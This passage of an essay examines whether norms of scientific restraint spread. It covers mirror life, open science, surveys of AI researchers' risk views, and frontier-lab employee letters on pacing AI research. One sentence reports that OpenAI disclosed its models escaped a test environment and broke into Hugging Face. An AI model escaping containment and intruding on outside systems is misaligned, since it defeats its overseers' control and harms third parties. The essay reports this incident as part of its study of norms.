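| 2025 | Participants at an Asilomar anniversary conference | Signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research shows it would not pose severe risks |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder | Listed mirror biology in its guidance on research open to misuse |
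| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | Said it would not fund work towards mirror organisms |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | Warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing |
| October 2026 | Ethics advisers to the European Commission | Called for discussion of where research should stop |

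Several other American funders have also ruled out such work or told grantees to avoid making it easier. These refusals are the only steps in the table with a direct effect, because a laboratory cannot build a mirror cell without money. An international group that includes the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute is drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who thinks a ban on deliberate attempts should be uncontroversial.

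Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. The most important step is probably building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists treat this as a red line, but others want mirror ribosomes for making drugs. Oehm argues for drawing the line well before the point of danger, so that a small violation does not put everyone at risk. That would also restrict useful research, so biologists would have to give up more than they do under the norm they have accepted so far.

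Scientists also disagree about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that some mirror peptides provoke strong immune responses in animals, and he thinks several common antibiotics would still work. Fady's centre is funding experiments on these questions that do not involve making a mirror organism.

No group is known to be trying to build mirror life, so the norm against it has held for two years. The norm has barely been tested, because anyone who broke it could not yet succeed. Like the 1899 ban on gas shells, it was adopted early, when complying meant giving up little.

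### Open science

Reformers of social science asked researchers to be more open, which is the opposite of what Szilard wanted. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. One cause was that researchers could try several analyses and publish the one that gave a significant result. Reformers wanted researchers to post their data online and to preregister their studies by recording their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results.

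Both practices take time, and preregistration can also leave a researcher without an exciting finding. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Because the journal accepts the paper in advance, the researcher still gets a publication without an exciting finding, much as Szilard and Breit tried to protect the credit of physicists who delayed publishing.

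This case has much better figures than the others. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (Ferguson, Littman and colleagues, 2023) covered authors published in leading journals and doctoral students at leading departments in four fields. Hardwicke and colleagues checked random samples of psychology articles published in 2014–17 and, later, in 2022.

| Measure | Posting data | Preregistration |
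|---|---|---|
| Social scientists who support it, 2020 survey | 88%, for data or code | 58% |
| Psychology articles that did it, 2014–17 | 2% | 3% |
| Psychology articles that did it, 2022 | 14% | 7% |

The survey covers a more elite group and more fields than the article counts do, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap between support and practice, but the gap is very large. Ferguson and colleagues also found that the share of scholars who had used at least one open practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% ten years later. A researcher who posted one dataset in ten years counts as an adopter, so this rise is weaker evidence of a cascade than it appears.

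Promises to share data are even weaker. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from 1,792 biomedical research teams whose papers stated that it was available on request. Only about 7% shared it.

Researchers also underestimated how many of their peers used open practices, according to Ferguson and colleagues. *Normative Dissonance in Science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) found similar pessimism about scientific conduct in general. It surveyed 3,247 NIH-funded scientists about ideals such as sharing findings and judging work on its merits. Most endorsed the ideals, but on average the respondents thought other scientists violated them more than followed them. Such pessimism can hold back a norm, just as pluralistic ignorance can.

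Journals have changed researchers' conduct faster than shifts in opinion have. In 2014 *Psychological Science* began printing a badge on articles with open data. Kidwell and colleagues (2016) found that the share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share at similar journals without badges changed little. Authors who already wanted to share their data may have chosen the journal with badges, so the badge probably explains only part of the rise.

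Leading medical journals went further and, from 2005, refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not entered in a public register. The number of trials in the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year. Drug companies complied along with academics, because the companies needed publication in those journals to persuade doctors that their products worked.

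### Size, cost and enforcement

| Case | Size of field | Cost of restraint | Who could defect | Who enforced it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Two groups doing the key experiment in early 1939 | Credit and research money | Either group | Colleagues, then journal editors | Weeks in 1939, then from June 1940 until wartime government control |
| Recombinant DNA | At least 134 scientists at Asilomar | Months of delay, then precautions | Any laboratory with the technique, later companies | Colleagues, then the NIH | Seven months, then looser rules |
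| Heritable editing | A few research groups and start-ups | Small for medicine, perhaps large for business | One company with a willing clinic | National laws and some licences | Broken after three years, but still widely held |
| Mirror life | Several teams that had taken early steps | A scientific ambition | Nobody for at least a decade | Some funders | Two years so far |
| Open science | Whole disciplines | Time and some positive results | Any author | Journals and funders | More than a decade, still partial |

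Restraint can fail even in a small field. The effort to restrain fission research involved the fewest laboratories but failed first, because it needed every laboratory to cooperate and one had good reasons to refuse. Open science involves far more people, but it can continue even if some researchers keep refusing to share their data, because each shared dataset is useful whatever other researchers do.

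Restraint became more reliable when people who controlled something researchers needed adopted the norm. Breit had the support of journal editors, the NIH controlled grants, and medical journals controlled space that drug companies wanted. In the earlier payoff calculation, these gatekeepers raised the penalty *f*, and some also lowered the cost *c* by protecting authors' credit. He Jiankui faced no such gatekeeper before he acted, only the risk of punishment afterwards.

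Conferences and funders could enforce a norm among academic AI researchers, who need publications and grants. A frontier laboratory can release a model without either, but it needs computing power, customers and skilled staff. Chip suppliers, large buyers or the laboratory's own researchers would therefore be better placed to hold it to a norm.

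## What do AI researchers believe, and what do they think their colleagues believe?

A laboratory's researchers can hold it to a safety norm only if enough of them want the norm and expect their colleagues to back them. We know a fair amount from surveys about how AI researchers see the risks of AI, less about which limits they would accept on their own work, and least about what they think their colleagues believe. It is easy to confuse these. Someone can fear a catastrophe, want more money for safety research and still object to anyone delaying a paper.

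### How worried are they?

Few AI researchers name human extinction as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers, in what they think is the largest survey of its kind. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written replies by topic. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey responses date from June and July 2024, although the paper came out in March 2026.

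The results of an earlier survey seem very different. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

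The two results can both be right. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted related worries separately, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk (3%), these come to at most 12%, since one reply could fall under several topics. So the 3% figure understates how many researchers worry most about losing control of AI, but those researchers are still a small minority.

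Researchers' probability estimates are rough. Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction from any "future AI advances" and another about extinction because humans could not control advanced AI. The second is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach because it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. For judging a norm's prospects, the open-ended question is probably the better guide to what researchers would campaign about unprompted, while the probabilities better indicate what they would concede in an argument.

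ChatGPT came out between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers expected powerful AI sooner in the second survey, but they weren't more worried about it. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median probabilities of extinction didn't change, and on a broader question the average chance they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The same group ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the results as still to come.

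Staff at Anthropic, a frontier AI laboratory, expect faster progress than the US public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's employees, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

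This does not show that Anthropic's staff favour restraint. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of researchers thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) was inevitable. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The group was also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

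### Support for safety research

For years, most AI researchers have wanted society to give safety research more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, in which 68% wanted this, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that they had changed the definition of safety research, which might explain some of the rise. But Grace and colleagues used the 2016 definition again in 2023, alongside a version with one more example, and found 70% support, so the change of definition can't explain the rise since 2016.

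Support for giving safety research more priority has barely grown since 2019, even though prominent researchers signed two widely publicised warnings about AI in 2023. Researchers may still want more safety research than they did in 2019, because they were asked whether it deserves more priority than it currently has. If safety research grew between the surveys, those who wanted more in 2023 were asking for a higher level than those who wanted more in 2019.

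Wanting more safety research requires little of a researcher who works on something else. Grace and colleagues described to survey respondents the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. More than half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

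Vague statements are also easy to agree with. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Still, only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

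Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and suggests that explaining those ideas would help. It might, but the worry could equally have come before the reading, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

### Which limits would they accept?

Researchers' support for limits on AI work depends a great deal on which limit is proposed. Zhang and colleagues asked whether institutions should practise pre-publication review, in which the ethical implications of work are seriously discussed before it is published. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed, but only 20% agreed strongly. A researcher can support such review without accepting that it might block publication.

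Of the same respondents, 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said this of the trained model. The old norm of scientific publication therefore applies much more strongly to methods than to models. If new norms spread more easily when they fit old ones, a norm against releasing dangerous models should meet less resistance than one against publishing dangerous methods.

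But in 2024 most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. The questions differ too much from those asked in 2019 to show that opinion had changed, but the answers suggest that many researchers might see a company that withholds a model as protecting its own power.

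Researchers readily accept some restrictions on the industry. Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Researchers in companies were almost as likely as those in universities (43% compared with 47%) to say companies should need the creator's explicit permission to do so.

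Slowing down has less support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally.

The assumption removes the usual objection that a laboratory that slows down alone will fall behind. Even so, in 2023 only about 35% of researchers wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted it faster and 27% were content with the current speed. Those who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by about three to one. A norm of slowing down would therefore have lacked majority support among AI researchers even if every rival had agreed to it. Opinion may have moved since then, particularly inside the frontier laboratories, where many employees signed the 2026 statement on pacing. But people choose whether to sign,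 so the signatures don't measure what share of researchers agree.

The figures on government regulation are also hard to compare over time. In 2022, 41% of researchers in one branch of AI thought governments should regulate the technology they worked on. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024, American AI experts and the American public both worried that regulation would fall short. Experts may have come to favor regulation more, or the second survey may only have reached different experts.

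### What they think their colleagues think

If researchers misjudge one another's views, a norm may have more support than anyone realises. The 41% figure comes from the most direct test of this, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The paper surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They gave their own views on some thirty statements, then guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree with each one.

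| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
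| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% |
| It is unethical to build and release a system that is easy to misuse | 57% | 59% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on how to do research. They thought their colleagues were much more enthusiastic about scale, and much less interested in other disciplines, than they were. Michael and colleagues suspect that some outspoken people in public debate had given a false impression of the field. But the average guess was almost exactly right on the statement closest to a safety norm, which was about releasing systems that are easy to misuse. It was also about right on government regulation and on whether artificial general intelligence should be a priority for the field.

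Some of the pattern may come from how people guessed. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the averages use the midpoint of each range, so random guesses would average 50%. In every row of the table, the average guess is closer to 50% than the true figure is, so respondents may simply have been unsure. The guess about misuse may also have been accurate partly by luck, because the true figure was near 50%. But uncertainty can't explain every error. Half the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit knowledge of linguistic structure, so random guesses would have been about right on average, but the average guess was at least 12 points too low.

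Individual guesses can also be far off even when their average is accurate. On regulation, 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would be in favour, which is about half the true figure or less. More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who said they were completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

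Whether correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues could start a cascade depends on the size and direction of the error. A researcher might argue publicly for more work with other disciplines only if 70% of colleagues agreed. This researcher would keep quiet while believing that 53% agree, but would speak up on learning that the true figure is 82%. If many colleagues are in the same position, public endorsement could spread rapidly once the figure is published. Publishing the finding that 59% object to easily misused systems would have no such effect, because researchers already guessed that figure. Learning that 41% favour regulation might even discourage an advocate who had assumed a majority did.

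Even when researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe, that may not be what keeps a practice from spreading. Michael and colleagues asked why researchers didn't do more work with other disciplines if 82% wanted it, and suggested that few of them knew how to get useful results that way, a problem that correcting their beliefs about one another would not solve.

People who hold an opinion may also lack the power to act on it. In the same survey, 74% said that private firms had too much influence on the field and 72% said that it focused too much on scale, but the firms that could afford to kept building larger models.

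Later surveys add little about what researchers think of one another's views on safety. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that about 55% of the respondents asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They interpret this mainly as a view about the public. But a researcher who expects colleagues to attribute such concerns to misunderstanding has a good reason not to voice them.

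Members of a newer panel of AI experts also predicted the panel's answers. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 would most closely match a rapid-progress scenario, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. This prediction was about their colleagues' views on AI progress, not on norms.

### Who does not answer

Most researchers who receive these surveys do not respond, and those who do differ from the rest in ways that matter for AI safety norms.

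| Survey | When | Answers | Response rate | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 77% in universities or research organisations |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | 66% academics |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at six leading venues |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | About 5% of those eligible | 73% academics, 58% in the United States |
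| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | More academic and less cited than those who did not answer |

O'Donovan and colleagues' rate counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.

A survey with a low response rate can mislead if researchers who worry about AI risk are more likely to answer it. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for taking part. They also checked for bias and found no sign that it was large. Their figures are therefore less likely to come from a self-selected group of pessimists.

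Surveys of this kind have the least data on the people with the most influence over frontier AI. Zhang and colleagues found that highly cited researchers and those in industry were less likely to respond. Specialist panels have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, included only nine who said they worked at a frontier AI company, and about 8% of those who gave a region were in Asia. A norm could have overwhelming support in all these samples even if the most influential people rejected it.

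In surveys that compare academics with people in industry, the gap varies by subject. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of academics but 58% of industry researchers thought private firms had too much influence. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were also more likely than academics to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the two groups' views on how openly to share research. In Field's survey, people in industry were more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, yet they disagreed more strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. At most about 18 people from industry took part, so either difference could be due to chance.

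Comparisons between countries are even harder, because the surveys reached few researchers in China. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey only in English, and 8% of those who said where they worked were in China. Researchers in China made up 3% of Michael and colleagues' sample, compared with 9% of the members of the field's main professional association. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who took it in the United States did. But very few of the respondents were doing research in China, and most of those with Chinese degrees had left the country, so the finding offers little encouragement for a conditional commitment between laboratories in the two countries.

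### From opinion to conduct

Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of the researchers they surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation decided to build them. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out in public. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid working on it themselves.

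These answers probably overstate what people would do. Saying in a survey that you would resign carries no risk, and threatening to resign is much less risky than leaving. What people say and what they do can differ widely. Social scientists, for example, supported open data far more than they practiced it. Still, stated intentions can matter. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

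Even if every answer were sincere, we could not infer from the 31% how a protest might spread. Some of these researchers might resign alone on the first day, while others might resign only if half their team did too. Telling them apart would require asking each person how many colleagues would have to resign first.

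## Do public statements by AI researchers show a cascade?

AI researchers answer surveys anonymously, but employers, colleagues and reporters can see who signed an open letter, so signed statements are the best record of which safety norms researchers will endorse in public. If a norm were cascading, signatures would come faster over time, and people would sign mainly because others had. The first is easy to check from the dates, but the second is hard to check because few people say why they signed.

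### From research priorities to a ban

The main statements since 2015 asked for very different things.

| Date | Demand | Who signed | What signing risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial | More than 8,000 people, including leading academics | Nothing |
| January 2017 | 23 principles for developing AI | More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, and many others | Very little |
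| July 2018 | No help with building lethal autonomous weapons | About 2,400 people and 160 organisations | Future military contracts |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | More than 30,000 people, few of them from frontier laboratories | Trouble with an employer, for laboratory staff |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Hundreds of researchers and the heads of three frontier laboratories | Some ridicule |
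| June 2024 | Protection for employees who warn of risks | 13 current and former laboratory employees | Jobs, shares and legal action |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 100,000 people, mostly outside AI | Little, except for laboratory staff |
| July 2026 | Tools for pacing automated AI research | More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies | Little where the employer agreed |
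| November 2026 | Recognition that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | More than 1,000 people | Little, except for Anthropic's staff |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the first four statements and the one in 2025. Its 2015 letter was only a call for research, so both people who feared advanced AI and people who hoped to sell it could sign. The 2017 principles came from a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants polled agreed with it, which excluded most demands that went against anyone's interests. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI endorsed a principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but about six years later their laboratories were racing each other to release chatbots.

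The 2018 pledge was unusual because its signatories made a promise about their own work. DeepMind signed, but it did not make weapons, so it gave up only possible future business.

The March 2023 letter called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Most signatories were not training such models, and no laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Its one 22-word sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but called for no specific action.

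The 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had the fewest signatures, but its signatories risked the most. The letter called on companies to stop using contracts to silence critics, to set up an anonymous channel for concerns, and not to punish employees who went public when that channel failed. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Of the five who still worked at a frontier laboratory, four withheld their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares.

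The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, signed it, but no head of a frontier laboratory did. Actors, clergy and politicians also signed, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of what AI researchers think. The same is true of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include trade unions, faith groups and campaign organisations.

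These totals don't show a single trend, because the demands and the people who could sign kept changing. The most useful comparison is among laboratory staff. Few of them asked for a pause in 2023, while more than 1,000 asked for pacing tools in 2026. Some may have become more worried, but the 2026 demand was also much easier to accept. Some had also signed earlier letters. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind signed the 2023 pause letter, and Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter under their own names.

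### A letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI research, appeared on 28 July 2026. It says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It argues that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need more time, and that nobody yet has the tools to gain it.

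The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer, and senior figures at Google DeepMind. Some signatories were not researchers, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

Those who signed the letter were not asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks the letter won wide support by asking only for preparation, using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and leaving the worst dangers vague.

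Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter progress but said it was "softpedaling". He wanted it to include a statement that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that statement but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. If so, the letter has as many signatures as it does partly because its requests were modest.

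The vague wording also let people who want different things support the request. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. All three endorsed the request, but they might disagree about when to use the tools.

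The timing does not look much like a cascade either. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count soon reached 1,171 and was 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many people had probably signed before publication, and only about 190 more signed over the next five days.

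People may also have been reacting to the same news rather than to one another. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Such an event could lead a thousand people to sign even if none of them cared who else had signed.

### What an employer's endorsement does to a signature

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. Employees of the two companies who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their management. In the earlier payoff calculation, the cost *c* of signing was close to zero for them, and it may have been negative for anyone who hoped to please a manager. Their signatures don't show whether they would give up a bonus,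 or anything else, to slow AI down.

The managers' endorsement makes each signature weaker evidence of what that employee would sacrifice, though it is still informative about the companies. Managers may also have endorsed the letter because so many of their staff supported it, in which case the employees had some influence.

Signatures from Google and Meta may be better evidence, because neither company had endorsed the letter when it came out. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Even with two employers in favour, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may dislike publicity, but others probably still saw a risk in signing by name.

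A February 2026 letter required more of its signers. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, so the employees were pressing their own managers to reject terms that a major customer wanted.

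The most effective employee letter in the industry had little to do with safety norms. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. Altman was back within days. The threat was credible partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made it much easier to leave.

One of Mowshowitz's readers concluded that employees' letters work when they pressure management, and doubted that a letter aimed at the US government would work. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such public signals are useful because they give officials cover to act. Both could be right, since cover makes it easier for officials to act but doesn't make them want to.

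### Why a cheap signature can still matter

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Scientists at rival companies could now see one another's names on a public list and know that everyone else could see them too.

It hardly matters for this purpose that signing was easy. A researcher who proposes a joint slowdown no longer has to fear that rivals will find the subject absurd. Some outside observers also changed their minds about how much support existed. Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, became more optimistic that the world would choose a cautious path, largely because of the letter. Mowshowitz called the letter strong evidence that there was more support than people had thought.

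But the common knowledge is only that a slowdown might be needed. The letter could not show whether OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did, as a conditional commitment would require. Schulman wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for such commitments themselves, before the government got involved.

### What share of staff signed?

Andrew Trask, who leads the nonprofit OpenMined, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn and counted the names on the letter's website, and Mowshowitz published the results. The last column below illustrates what share of technical staff would have signed if 40% of each company's staff and 85% of its signers did technical work. Both percentages are invented, and together they multiply each share by 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1.

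| Company | Signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of technical staff, if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 9% |

The share of staff who signed can vary greatly depending on which employees are counted. Some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, and the 199 signatures are about 0.1% of the more than 180,000 people Google's parent company employed at the end of 2024. At Anthropic, counting only technical staff brings the share close to the 25% that tipped the naming groups described earlier. Counting a narrower group, such as alignment researchers, would probably bring it well above a third.

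Even if we knew the exact figure, we would learn little about a tipping point, because the people who signed the letter have not adopted any new conduct. To form a committed minority like the confederates in the naming experiment, they would have to act differently, for example by refusing to work on automated AI research until the tools for pacing it exist. Employees who didn't sign are not necessarily opponents, since some may have been on holiday or never seen the letter.

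Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure is no more useful here. If we count companies and assume there are six frontier laboratories, the letter had the support of a third of them as soon as Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, although endorsing it did not require either company to slow down.

The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, lower at OpenAI, which endorsed the letter, and lowest at Google, which had said nothing. We would expect this if an employer's approval makes people more willing to sign. But Anthropic has also long recruited people who worry about AI risk, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

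### What followed

Other people soon built on the letter. Within about a week, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out options for American rules that could later expand into an international agreement. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own top scientists had called for a "pause button", and demanded that the companies pause at once. The original letter had not asked for an immediate pause, but Sanders could still quote it against the companies, much as Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act against their government.

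Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further than the letter by calling for a slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Business Times reported that Altman and Musk backed the call, but that it was unclear how far the companies would go (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026). Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

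Those nine hours are the best evidence of a cascade in any of these statements. Competitors copied one another almost at once, with little time for anyone to be persuaded. Musk's support was notable because xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had been missing from the July letter. But the competitors copied a public endorsement, which companies can give for several reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

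Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, made a larger sacrifice. He left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay appeared and accused both Anthropic, where he worked, and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

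Unlike the earlier statements, this one blamed a company by name, and blame is a sign of a norm. The evidence is mixed, though, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Some of them may have objected to Anthropic's inconsistency without wanting it to slow down. Anthropic was also easy to criticize for inconsistency because it had said more about restraint than most of its rivals.

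Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors and a six-week delay to one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed these steps but thought they did not go far enough.

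### Who is missing?

The US government is a critical actor for the July letter because the letter calls for US leadership. Altman had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, but White found that policymakers had mixed reactions to the September call and no agreed approach.

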